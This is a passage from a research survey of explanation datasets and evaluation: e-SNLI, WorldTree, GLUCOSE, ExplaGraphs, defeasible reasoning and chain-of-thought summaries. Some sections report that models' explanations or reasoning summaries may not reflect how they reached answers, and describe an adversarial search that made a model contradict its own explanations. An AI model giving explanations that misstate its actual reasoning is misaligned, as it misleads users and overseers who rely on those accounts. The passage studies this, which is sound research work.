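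Wiegreffe and Marasović seem to be right that using templates isn't itself a flaw, but the wording can reveal the label. A network given only e-SNLI explanations recovered the label 96.8% of the time. Part of that accuracy must come from the explanations' content, but the phrase "just because" is a strong hint on its own. Models trained on these explanations also produce template-like text on a related task. Wiegreffe and Marasović accept that templates affect later models, and they want dataset builders to document the templates.

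Regular wording also makes explanations easier to test. Camburu and colleagues (2019) turned a model's explanation into a contradictory one by deleting "not" or switching to another label's template, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". Another model then proposed a replacement for the input's second sentence that might lead the first model to produce the contradictory explanation. Given a premise about a man snowboarding in midair and the second sentence "A guy is outside in the snow", the model explained that "Snowboarding is done outside." When the second sentence was replaced with "The guy is outside", it explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside."

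The method started from 9,824 test pairs and found an estimated 443 distinct contradictions with realistic sentences. Only 2.6% of the test pairs had an explanation with no "not" to delete and no template to switch. A contradiction could mean that the model misreported its reasons or that it reasoned differently the second time, and either is a fault.

### What people can explain

Better instructions are of limited help if people don't know their own reasons. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2022) draws on psychology to argue that researchers shouldn't assume human explanations record valid reasoning.

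Tan first separates three things that researchers call explanations. A proximal mechanism describes how the text leads to the label. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the mechanism is that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and the date belongs to "released". Evidence is the two relevant sentences, which in Tan's view don't explain anything by themselves. A procedure is a rule to follow, such as looking for "and his wife" between two names to decide whether the people are married. A programmer could turn that rule into code, but it doesn't explain why the words matter.

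People may know an answer without being able to explain the mechanism behind it. Most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain how. Nearly everyone knows not to slap a stranger, but few could derive this from a moral theory. People's reports about their own thinking can also be badly wrong. Tan cites classic work by Nisbett and Wilson on this, along with research on admissions, where people can use legitimate information to justify preferences that really depend on race.

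This second problem applies less directly to e-SNLI and CoS-E, because their workers justified a given label rather than reporting how they had reached one. But, as Tan points out, people can also explain incorrect labels. A convincing gold explanation is therefore weak evidence that its label is right.

Even good explanations leave out steps, because people don't start from axioms. Tan gives an e-SNLI pair in which men "appear to be attending a gay pride festival" in the first sentence and "are attending a festival" in the second. The worker's explanation is "The men are attending the festival." It leaves out the obvious step, that a pride festival is a festival, but also the one step that someone might question, from appearing to attend to attending. Tan doesn't regard incomplete explanations as useless, and wants researchers to study which parts people choose to mention. The missing steps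 become a problem when someone tries to translate an explanation into formal logic.

### Chain of thought

The main free-text explanation today is the chain of thought. In 2019, Rajani and colleagues had already tried generating explanations before the answer ("reasoning") and after it ("rationalization"). For reasoning, the model's input was the question and answer options, followed by "commonsense says". For rationalization, the input also included the chosen answer and ended with "because".

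Explanations generated before the answer were often identical to those generated after it, or differed only slightly. People who saw only the explanation picked the model's answer 42% of the time in both cases, so a reader may be unable to tell from the text alone which kind it is. But explanations supplied before the answer did influence it. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%.

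On the five-option questions, however, BERT did slightly worse with the generated explanations (55.7%) than without them (56.7%). In one case, the explanation gave the correct answer, a dresser drawer, as the only place to store linens, but BERT chose another option.

Camburu and colleagues built a stricter version in 2018, in which one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy dropped from about 84% to 82%, but more of the explanations were correct. A modern reasoning model, however, still has access to the question when it answers, so its answer may not depend on its chain of thought, and finding out whether it does takes experiments.

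A chain of thought is mainly meant to improve the answer, so it looks more like rough working than like an e-SNLI sentence. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes Claude restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. *Reasoning models*, a similar guide from OpenAI published in 2026, gives the length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the chain is faithful, it includes the reason for the answer along with the failed attempts.

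### What reasoning models show to users

Most users of the leading commercial models don't see a model's raw chain of thought. Some did in early 2025. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. By late 2026, no setting in Anthropic's developer interface returned the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summary, and for recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers receive the summary only if they request it. Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent misuse. Some of its models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

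OpenAI's guide, which covers GPT-5.5, likewise says that users can get a summary of the model's reasoning on request, but not the raw text. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for Gemini, which returns only the final output by default. Models with downloadable weights can be more open. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning.

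A summary of a model's chain of thought can mislead because the chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer, or because the summary may not reflect the chain. Users can't check the summary against the chain unless they can see the chain. An explanation in the answer itself doesn't solve the problem. The model writes it after the hidden thinking, perhaps with the answer already settled, so it may be closer to what Rajani and colleagues called rationalization.

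Summaries also differ in how much they explain. In OpenAI's example, the question is what the capital of France is. The summary calls the answer well known and mentions perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is simply "The capital of France is Paris." This describes a plan that the model apparently dropped, and gives almost no reason to believe the answer. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary contains three divisions:

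1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last non-zero remainder is 21, which is the answer. Anyone can check these lines with a calculator, whatever else the hidden text contained.

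## Underlying facts

An underlying fact is a single statement about the world that the answer depends on, whether or not the input states it. Listing these facts splits an explanation into statements that a reader can check one at a time, like the three divisions in Anthropic's example. Most datasets in this format use school science questions, and the lists range from one to sixteen facts.

### One fact, then two

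OpenBookQA imitates an open-book exam. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) gave each crowd worker one of 1,326 science facts. The worker thought of a second fact to combine with it and wrote a multiple-choice question that needed both. One of the 5,957 questions asks which of four objects would let the most heat through. The answer is a steel spoon, and the recorded fact is "Metal is a thermal conductor." A reader has to add that steel is a metal and that heat travels through thermal conductors.

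The workers also wrote down their second facts, but the dataset includes these only as optional extras because they were often incomplete or only loosely related to the question. Still, a 2018 model answered 55.8% of questions correctly with the science fact alone and 76.9% with both facts. Some of that gain may come from hints, since the person who wrote the second fact also wrote the answer. The science fact was unnecessary for 21 of 100 sampled questions. For example, one can answer that clouds are gray on a rainy day without knowing that clouds produce rain.

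Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *QASC*, recorded both facts and the conclusion. Their workers started from one fact, searched 17 million sentences for another, and wrote down what followed from the pair. For example, uneven heating of air produces wind, and people use wind to produce electricity, so they can harness uneven heating of air for electricity. The linking term, "wind", could not appear in the conclusion or the question. In general form, with *x* as the heating, *y* as the wind and *z* as the electricity:

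relation₁(*x*, *y*) and relation₂(*y*, *z*) ⇒ relation₃(*x*, *z*)

Khot and colleagues checked 50 of the 9,980 questions. Seven needed only one fact, and four used neither of the recorded facts. The other 39 contained 25 different combinations of relations, so a model can't learn one rule for joining facts and use it for every question.

### Valid and invalid pairs

Two facts can share many words with a question without supporting the answer. In *Learning to Explain*, Jhamtani and Clark (2020) collected examples of this for eQASC, an extension of QASC. A search program used shared words to find up to ten pairs of facts per question, and three crowd workers judged whether each pair was a reasonable case for the answer. Only about 26% of the 98,780 pairs passed.

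One question is what eats krill and plankton, and the answer is sponges. A valid pair of facts is that filter feeders eat krill and plankton, and that sponges are filter feeders. An invalid pair is that whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and that sponges contain microscopic animals. The label "invalid" also covers pairs in which one fact was enough on its own and pairs on which the workers reached no majority. Agreement among the workers was only fair, with a kappa of 0.37.

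Jhamtani and Clark also replaced repeated nouns with letters to expose the pattern behind each pair. One pattern was "X contains Y, and Z are in X, so Z are in Y." It seemed to work for cells, nuclei and proteins, since nuclei contain proteins. It failed for smog, ozone and particulates, since ozone doesn't contain particulates. The conclusion doesn't follow in either case, but people probably accept the first because they already know its conclusion is true. Judges risk making the same mistake whenever they see the correct answer.

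Every QASC question has at least one valid pair by design, but the search program used to build eQASC found one for only 76% of questions. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) compares that figure with the 90% accuracy models had reached on QASC and infers that explaining is harder than answering, which the comparison doesn't support. When Jhamtani and Clark added the original pair to the candidates, their model ranked a valid pair first for 82% of questions, up from 54%.

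### R4C's triples

The sentences marked in HotpotQA often contain more than the answer needs. One sentence marked for the Malfunkshun question states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but the reasoning uses only the second fact. For *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) had workers write only the necessary facts as triples, such as "Andrew Wood", "is lead singer of", "Malfunkshun". The dataset covers 4,588 HotpotQA questions and has three sets of triples, called derivations, for each. About two thirds of the derivations have only two triples.

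A program scores a model's derivation by pairing the model's triples with those of a reference so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It does this for each of the three references and keeps the best result. Suppose a model writes three triples, the reference has five, and the paired triples have similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The total similarity is 1.9, so precision is 1.9 / 3 = 0.63 and recall is 1.9 / 5 = 0.38.

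The similarity depends on how many characters must be added, removed or replaced to turn one phrase into the other. This is a crude measure of meaning, because two phrases that mean the same thing can score lower than two that contradict each other. If the number of changes is divided by the length of the longer phrase and subtracted from one, "is in" and "is located in" get a similarity of 0.38, but "is a member of" and "is not a member of" get 0.78. Extra references help when a correct paraphrase scores too low. Derivations by qualified workers scored an F1 of 69.0 against one reference and 75.6 against three, and most of the improvement was in the wording of the relations.

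### One WorldTree question in full

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) explains 1,680 elementary science questions from real exams, using about six facts for each. The second edition, *WorldTree V2* (Xie, Thiem and colleagues, 2020), has about 5,100 questions, including some for middle school, and up to 16 facts per question. Trained annotators took about 15 minutes per explanation, and a second annotator reviewed each one.

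Every fact must share a word with the question, the answer or another fact in the list. These shared words link the facts into a graph without anyone drawing the links by hand. Annotators also label each fact with a role. Central facts state the principle the question tests, and grounding facts connect that principle to the particular case. Lexical glue connects two wordings of the same thing and is needed only because facts must share words. The first edition also had a background role for optional facts.

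One question is what water molecules do as the water starts to freeze, and the answer is that they decrease in speed. The table shows the facts that Xie and colleagues give (the second is reworded) and the shared words that matter to the argument.

| Fact | Role | Shared words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freezing means matter changes from a liquid into a solid by decreasing heat energy. | Central | "freeze" with the question; "heat energy" with fact 4 |
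| 2. When a substance's temperature falls, its molecules move slower. | Central | "molecules" with the question; "substance" with fact 3; "temperature" with fact 4 |
| 3. Water is a kind of substance. | Grounding | "water" with the question |
| 4. Temperature is a measure of heat energy. | Grounding | "heat energy" with fact 1; "temperature" with fact 2 |
| 5. "To slow down" means to decrease speed. | Lexical glue | "slow" with fact 2; "decrease" and "speed" with the answer |

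To get from the question to the answer, a reader starts with the fact that freezing water loses heat energy (fact 1). Temperature measures heat energy (fact 4), so the water's temperature falls. Water is a substance (fact 3), so its molecules move slower (fact 2), which is the same as decreasing in speed (fact 5).

The list doesn't include the order 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 or the intermediate conclusion that the water's temperature falls. That conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because pure water stays at 0 °C while it freezes, even though it is losing heat. Each of the five facts is acceptable school science, so someone who checks them one by one will probably miss this problem and approve the explanation.

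The shared words have no direction, so they can't show which facts support which. Some of the links they create are also accidental. "Decrease" links fact 1 directly to the answer, but fact 1 is about heat energy and the answer is about speed. EntailmentBank, a later dataset, arranges WorldTree facts into trees that include the intermediate conclusions.

The roles are also slightly inconsistent. "Temperature is a measure of heat energy" is a grounding fact here, but it was lexical glue in a very similar example from the first edition.

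### How deep a list should go

Any fact in a list could itself need explaining. Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which characteristic would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire. The answer is thick bark. They describe four levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

| Reader | Facts added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Science teacher | Bark is a protective covering on a tree. | 1 |
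| Fourth-grade student | Thicker objects resist damage better. | 2 |
| Five-year-old | Protecting means preventing harm; fire harms living things, including trees; thickness measures how thick something is; a tree is a living thing. | 6 |
| First principles | Protecting a living thing helps it survive. | 7 |

Jansen and colleagues aimed between the last two levels because they couldn't assume that a program learning from the explanations would know what a child knows. They stopped short of first principles because writing out that much implicit knowledge was too laborious. Xie and colleagues informally aimed to make the second edition's explanations meaningful to a five-year-old, but say they didn't test whether they had succeeded.

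The well-known figure of six facts per question depends partly on the intended reader. A teacher might need only one fact for the same question, and some of the same researchers reported an average of four in an earlier study. No list is complete for every reader, and even the seven-fact version omits the fact that a forest fire is a kind of fire.

### Counting what an exam requires

WorldTree annotators had to reuse an existing fact whenever one fitted, so researchers can count how often each fact appears. In the second edition, "An animal is a kind of organism" appears in 179 explanations, while many specialised facts, such as what fiberglass is made of, appear in one.

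They can also estimate how many facts the whole subject requires, because each new question needs fewer new facts than the last. From the first edition, Jansen and colleagues fitted a curve for the number of facts *R* needed to explain *Q* questions. In simplified form, it is:

*R* = 434 + 5,426 × (1 − e^(−0.00054*Q*))

As *Q* grows, *R* levels off near 5,900, which was rounded to 6,000. For the second edition's 5,114 questions, the curve predicts about 5,500 facts, but the explanations use 7,737. Xie and colleagues raised the estimate to between 14,000 and 25,000. Adding middle-school questions accounts for some of the increase, but the two figures fit the data about equally well, so the method evidently describes the existing questions well but is poor at predicting the facts that others will need. It also assumes that exam writers keep using the same sort of examples. A question about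 orchids instead of oak trees may need new grounding facts even if the principle is the same.

### Scoring a list against a gold list

A common test gives a model a question and its answer, and has it rank every fact in the WorldTree collection by how likely it is to be in the gold explanation. The usual score is average precision. At the position of each gold fact, the scorer works out what share of the facts so far are gold, then averages these shares. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the question is why a meteor heats up as it compresses the air in front of it. A simple word-matching program ranked the five gold facts 1st, 7th, 137th, 215th and 8,650th:

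(1/1 + 2/7 + 3/137 + 4/215 + 5/8650) / 5 = 0.27

*TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task on Multi-Hop Inference for Explanation Regeneration* (Jansen and Ustalov, 2019) reports a best average score of 0.56 across questions in a competition on this task. Scoring against a single gold explanation counts good alternatives as mistakes.

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how much this matters. Two language models shortlisted about 29 facts per question, and experienced science teachers rated each fact as core, important, extra detail or irrelevant, with two teachers rating each fact independently. They considered 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, but they found another 80,600 relevant facts that the gold lists lacked, or about 18 per question, and rated more than half of these as core or important. Their agreement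 was moderate (a kappa of 0.46), mostly because some teachers wanted fuller explanations than others, so the depth problem affects experts too.

The teachers' ratings changed which model scored best. When the gold lists were the standard, RoBERTa scored 0.57 and a model trained on the ratings scored 0.49. When core and important facts counted as correct, RoBERTa scored 0.61 and the other model scored 0.63.

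Jansen and colleagues then had three models produce whole explanations, each about eight facts long, for 50 questions. They measured relevance as the share of a model's facts that bear on the question. An explanation counted as complete in the automatic scoring if it contained every important fact from the gold list, and in the manual scoring if an expert found no significant gap between question and answer.

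| Model | Relevant facts, automatic → manual | Complete explanations, automatic → manual |
|---|---|---|
| T5, which writes facts | 53% → 82% | 10% → 44% |
| TFR-BERT, which ranks facts | 72% → 93% | 36% → 72% |
| Schemas, which fill hand-made patterns | 74% → 79% | 21% → 44% |

Automatic scoring missed at least half of the complete explanations for every model, and it gave the schemas twice T5's score, although experts found them equal. The first manual judgements could have been generous because one of the paper's authors made them, but a teacher agreed with 89% of the judgements about completeness.

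For example, the answer to one question about clearing trees from land is soil erosion. The gold explanation is that trees are plants, plants have roots, roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model instead listed three definitions and the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases with deforestation. The two explanations share no facts, so the automatic completeness score was zero, but the experts accepted the model's version. The model's explanation is arguably too easy, since "as deforestation increases, soil erosion will increase" almost restates the answer.

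More ratings won't fully solve this, because the teachers found it hard to judge a fact without seeing the rest of the explanation. A fact's usefulness depends on which other facts are included. Writing several gold lists per question, as was done for R4C, is practical for explanations of two or three facts, but Jansen and colleagues doubt that it would work for longer ones.

### Knowing the facts and combining them

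A model that lists the right facts may still fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of cases in which a model answers both single steps correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Earlier researchers found the gap in GPT-3, and the paper confirms it in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set?" The models knew nearly all the individual facts but each answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. When they failed, they typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" instead of "Copenhagen". In a multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failures of this kind in up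 to 18% of cases.

Part of the reason may be how models store facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on invented facts and some combinations of them. The network learned every fact, but it could make new combinations only if the second fact had already been part of a combination in training. Otherwise its performance stayed near chance.

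The network's lower layers found the linking item, the equivalent of Denmark. But when the network learned a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only turned it into output, so the upper layers were never trained to look up that fact from a linking item. When Zhang and colleagues made the network pass its results through the same layers a second time, it could combine the facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but could rarely give the birthday of "X's friend" for a held-out group of people.

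These tests mostly use small models that answer immediately, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to a leading model of late 2026 that writes a chain of thought first. Once the model has written "Denmark", the second step is an ordinary single-fact question. In *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote out its working for 1,319 school maths problems. The working was correct for 1,201 of them, but the final answer was still wrong for 33 of these (2.7%). The working was incorrect for the other 118, but the model still answered 8 of them correctly.

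## Commonsense rules and the graphs built from them

A commonsense rule connects two events or states, such as a car cutting in front of a cyclist and the cyclist swerving, whereas a fact such as "Metal is a thermal conductor" describes one kind of thing. As the Aristotle example showed, people rarely state such rules, and most of the rules have exceptions.

### Why Gage turned his bike

*GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of rules that explain events in five-sentence stories. Crowd workers explained one sentence at a time by filling in up to ten "dimensions", five for what came before the event and five for what came after. In one story, Gage is riding his bike when a car turns in front of him. He turns sharply, falls off and skins his knee. The table shows the dimensions for the sentence in which Gage turns his bike.

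| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 1. A car turned in front of him | 6. He fell off his bike |
| Emotion or drive | 2. He wants safety | 7. Not applicable |
| Location | 3. He was close to a car | 8. He was further from the car |
| Possession | 4. He possesses a bike | 9. Not applicable |
| Other attribute | 5. Not applicable | 10. Not applicable |

Every explanation has an antecedent, a connective and a consequent. Workers built the antecedent and the consequent by filling slots for a subject, a verb, objects and prepositions. Some slots had a fixed list of options, so a motive could only use "feel", "want" or "like". The workers then turned the statement about Gage into a general rule, with labels to keep track of who and what was involved. In simplified notation, the pair for dimension 1 is:

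a car turned in front of him → *causes/enables* → Gage turned his bike

thing A turns in front of vehicle B, which belongs to person C → *causes/enables* → C turns B away from A

Someone who has never heard of Gage can still judge the second line. How far to generalise depends on the dimension. In the rule about Gage's motive, for example, turning a bike becomes moving away from something dangerous, with no mention of a vehicle.

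Mostafazadeh and colleagues started with 18 dimensions and cut them to the ten that workers could reliably tell apart. They also merged "cause" and "enable", because workers disagreed too often about which one applied. This made the rules easier to collect but less informative. In another story, Karen makes a lasagna and takes it to a party, and the human-written rule is that preparing a dish causes or enables taking it to an event. Cooking a dish makes it possible to take it to an event, but most dishes are never taken to one, so using the rule to predict what happens after cooking would usually give the wrong answer.

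The 371 workers wrote about 335,000 pairs of a specific statement and a general rule, or about 670,000 annotations, on 4,881 stories. Many pairs only connect two sentences already in the story. In about two thirds of the cases sampled (100 for each of the two event dimensions), at least one worker had added something from outside the story.

### ConceptNet and ATOMIC

Researchers already had two large collections of commonsense knowledge. One, ConceptNet, is a knowledge graph, a network of everyday words and phrases joined by labelled links. The version described in *Text-To-KG Alignment* (2023) has 799,273 words and phrases and about 2.5 million links. The phrases can have any wording, but the relation on each link must come from a fixed list. Most links classify things (an apple is a fruit), though some are causal (revenge motivates killing). Others make little sense without context, such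 as "killing requires eating breakfast".

ATOMIC has 877,000 if-then descriptions of the likely causes and effects of about 24,000 events. For a person who "arrives the next day", the possible intentions include going on vacation and attending a reunion, and the possible effects include having time to relax and meeting friends. ATOMIC doesn't record which effect goes with which intention, though a reader can guess that the person would relax on the vacation and meet friends at the reunion. GLUCOSE avoids this problem by tying all the explanations of an event to one story.

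To estimate the overlap, Mostafazadeh and colleagues looked for rules with similar main verbs and more than half their words in common. Of the rules about the cause of an event, 7.8% had a match in ATOMIC and 1.2% had one in ConceptNet. For rules about its effects, the figures were 5.3% and 1.9%, and rules about location or possession had no matches. They treat these figures as upper limits, but their method would miss rules that express the same idea in different words.

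### Separating inference from wording

Models can learn to write these rules. In *CIS²*, Li, Martin and Callison-Burch (2022) give average human ratings of 2.5 out of 3 for rules from a T5 model trained on GLUCOSE and 2.8 for human-written rules. They criticize the automatic score, BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. One side of every rule restates the sentence being explained, so a model can raise its score by copying that sentence.

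Li and colleagues tested this by retraining T5 with parts of the story missing. With the whole story, the specific statements scored 70.7. With every sentence except the one to be explained, they scored 41.6. When the model had only the sentences before that one, the score was 35.9, and adding the sentence itself raised it to 68.3. Li and colleagues accept that a model can hardly explain a sentence it hasn't seen. But although 35.9 is about half of 70.7, it doesn't mean that the model did half of the inference.

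In their alternative task, CIS², the model returns only the numbers of two story sentences and the relation between them. If Fred wakes up late in the first sentence and misses his bus in the second, the answer is that the first causes or enables the second. One of the two sentences is known from the start, so choosing the other at random gives 25% accuracy. A T5 model trained on this task got 66.2%. The model trained to write full rules got 61.9% after software converted its rules to sentence numbers, so it had learned a good deal of inference along with the wording. The two models trained without the sentence to be explained did worse than chance.

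The comparison between 66.2% and 61.9% depends on how similarity is measured. Software also produced the correct answers, by finding the story sentence most similar to what the worker wrote. When Li and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU instead of a language model, the order reversed, with 57.2% for the CIS² model and 66.0% for the other. Sentence numbers can't represent a cause that isn't in the story. CIS² therefore tests whether a model can connect events, but not whether it can supply unstated knowledge, and supplying that knowledge is the main reason for writing the rules down.

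### Rules that hold only usually

Commonsense rules are defeasible, which means that they usually hold but new information can defeat a conclusion drawn from them. Strict logic doesn't work like this. If a conclusion φ follows strictly from a set of premises Γ, it still follows after the addition of any further premises Δ:

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) uses the standard counterexample from research on defeasible reasoning. Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies. A sensible person who learns that Tweety is a penguin drops the conclusion, although both premises are still true.

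Linguists call statements like "Birds fly" generics. Counting cases is not enough to check them. "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are right-handed, while "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though only some ducks do.

The outcome in an explanation is already known, so new information can defeat the link between the cause and the outcome, but not the outcome itself. Suppose Gage's story also mentioned that he never saw the car and turned to avoid a dog. The explanation that he turned because of the car would then be wrong, even though every statement in it would still be true: the car turned in front of him, he turned his bike, and people generally steer away from cars.

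### Stating the exceptions

The simplest remedy is to mark a rule as having exceptions. *SKATE* (McFate, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that helps people turn English sentences into formal rules, partly by suggesting rules from a model trained on GLUCOSE. Users mark rules that have exceptions with "often", as in "Often people want to eat tasty food". Experts used the tool to enter rules from children's stories, and 85% of their entries were at least close to the intended meaning.

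One of the original rules was that a small animal "might" get afraid when a larger one approaches. In the entry, the small animal "often" feels fear, a stronger claim that still received full marks as a paraphrase. "Often" also implies that there are exceptions without identifying them.

A more specific rule can identify exceptions to a general one. "Penguins don't fly" overrides "Birds fly" because all penguins are birds. But sometimes neither rule is more specific. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so the rules "Quakers are pacifists" and "Republicans are not pacifists" don't settle whether he was a pacifist. An explanation that cited only one of these rules would look reasonable, whichever one it cited. Requiring reasons against the alternative answers, as ECQA does, would reveal the conflict.

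People can usually think of an exception to a rule in a particular case, even though nobody can list every exception in advance. Rudinger and colleagues used this in 2020 to build δ-NLI, partly from ATOMIC. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), some people sitting around a rectangular table suggests a work meeting, but learning that they are toddlers makes this much less likely. Crowd workers wrote updates like this one, and a model has to label each as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. Updates are not allowed to contradict the premise directly, so they have to affect the step from the premise to the conclusion, much like the dog in Gage's story.

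### How models handle exceptions

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of defeasible reasoning. One question was whether we can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult, given that adults have driving licences and she doesn't have one. GPT-4 gave the expected answer, yes, while a smaller model, Mixtral, answered no. Several leading models did well overall, but most of the 28 either failed to distinguish defeasible from strict inference or treated generics as if they had no exceptions.

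Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75% without it. However, the expected answers came from experts in logic, and people in psychological studies often reject some of the same inferences, so many would probably give the same answer as Mixtral about Mary.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models revise their conclusions during a conversation. Each conversation starts with rules about invented things, such as a "Kitylu", so that a model can't rely on remembered facts about real things, such as penguins. New facts then arrive one at a time. After each one, the model is asked whether a conclusion holds and, in one part of the test, whether the new fact strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

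In that part, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but it dropped the conclusion only 20.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 dropped it 3.5% of the time. Not every model has this problem. Gemma-4-31B was only 9 points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones. For Qwen3-32B, the difference was 67 points without its thinking mode and 1 point with it. But thinking before answering evidently doesn't always prevent the problem, since GPT-5-mini also thinks before it answers.

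Some of the apparent inconsistency may arise because, in ordinary English, someone can agree that a fact weakens a conclusion and still accept the conclusion. In DERELAB, however, these facts defeat the conclusion outright. The labels also depended heavily on question order. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26% when Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect first. So when a model's explanation correctly states an exception, that is weak evidence that the model took the exception into account in its answer.

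### ExplaGraphs

Explaining an answer often takes more than one rule, and one way to combine rules is to join them into a graph. The links in WorldTree come from shared words and have no direction. *EXPLAGRAPHS* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) uses arrows labelled with relations such as "causes", "is a" and "desires". It adapts these relations from ConceptNet and gives each one a negative version, such as "not desires". Its nodes are short phrases, whereas each node in a graph of reasoning steps is a whole step.

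The task is to decide whether an argument supports or counters a belief, and to explain the decision with a graph. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, give an example in which the belief is that cosmetic surgery should be banned and the argument is that it isn't worth the risk. The argument supports the belief, and the gold explanation is a chain:

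cosmetic surgery —*is a*→ risky —*used for*→ human body —*has property*→ precious —*desires*→ banned —*used for*→ risk

A valid graph must have three to eight links, use only relations from the list, and keep each phrase to at most three words. It must include at least two phrases from the belief and two from the argument. All its parts must be connected, and the arrows must not form a loop. The chain above meets all these conditions. "Cosmetic surgery" and "banned" come from the belief, and "cosmetic surgery" and "risk" come from the argument.

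Each link in a graph should also make sense, and the graph as a whole should connect the argument to the belief without gaps, support only one stance, and do more than restate the belief. The example is much weaker on these criteria. Its writer seems to have used "desires" to mean "should be", and even then it isn't clear why something precious should be banned. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that some links in their graphs aren't literally factual, but argue that the context makes them necessary.

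Workers first wrote beliefs and arguments on 71 debate topics. In most rounds, they tried to fool a model that predicted the stance, so that the examples would require more unstated knowledge. Other workers drew the graphs while software checked the structure. Three more people then inferred the stance from the belief and the graph, without seeing the argument. If the majority got the stance wrong or judged the graph incorrect, a different worker added, removed or replaced links. With these repairs, the share of graphs that passed rose from 67% to 81% and then 90%. The dataset has 3,166 examples, and 79% of the graphs contain a phrase that is in neither the belief nor the argument.

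Scoring first checks whether the model got the stance right, then whether its graph is structurally valid, and then whether the graph's meaning is correct. A model must pass each level to be scored on the next. People judged the meaning in the results below, and an automatic judge agreed with them only 68% of the time. Other scores compare the graph with the gold graph or measure whether removing a link makes another model less confident of the stance.

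| Source of the graph | Correct stance (%) | Valid structure as well (%) | Correct meaning as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, stance first | 87.2 | 38.7 | 10.5 |
| T5, graph first | 69.0 | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| Model with enforced structure, graph first | 72.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| People | 91.0 | 91.0 | 80.3 |

Requiring graphs to be connected and have no loops produced many more valid graphs but hardly any more that made sense. Human-written graphs raised a model's stance-prediction accuracy from 87% to 91%, whereas model-generated graphs lowered it.

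Han and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on the development set. It got about 95% of stances right, but at most 28% of its responses had both the right stance and a valid graph, even when it was given six examples and a list of the relations. FLAN-T5-XXL, a much smaller model, got 92% of stances right and 62% right with a valid graph after it was trained on the dataset and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. By the automatic judge, 48% of its graphs were also correct in meaning. GPT-4 is now old, so its trouble with the format is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

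The rewards could also make graphs worse. When Han and colleagues let a model drift too far from its earlier training, its graph for the cosmetic surgery example repeated links. The graph also contained a loop, with cosmetic surgery linked to plastic surgery as a synonym and plastic surgery linked back in the same way.

In a blind comparison of 100 examples, two assessors ranked the gold graph first in 87 of their 200 rankings and last in 75. Its average rank was barely better than that of the graphs from reinforcement learning. The assessors agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.18), so the small difference may mean little. But a model can lose points for failing to match a gold graph even when people dislike that graph.

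### COPA-SSE's fixed relations and free wording

An explanation built only from existing ConceptNet links would be easy for software to process, but the right links may be missing. In one question, a flashlight is dead, and the answer is that its owner replaced the batteries. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022), in *COPA-SSE*, searched ConceptNet for a path from "battery" to "replace", and the only one they found passed through irrelevant facts. Free text doesn't have this limitation, but when one of the researchers read 1,200 of the prose explanations in CoS-E, only a small fraction seemed acceptable.

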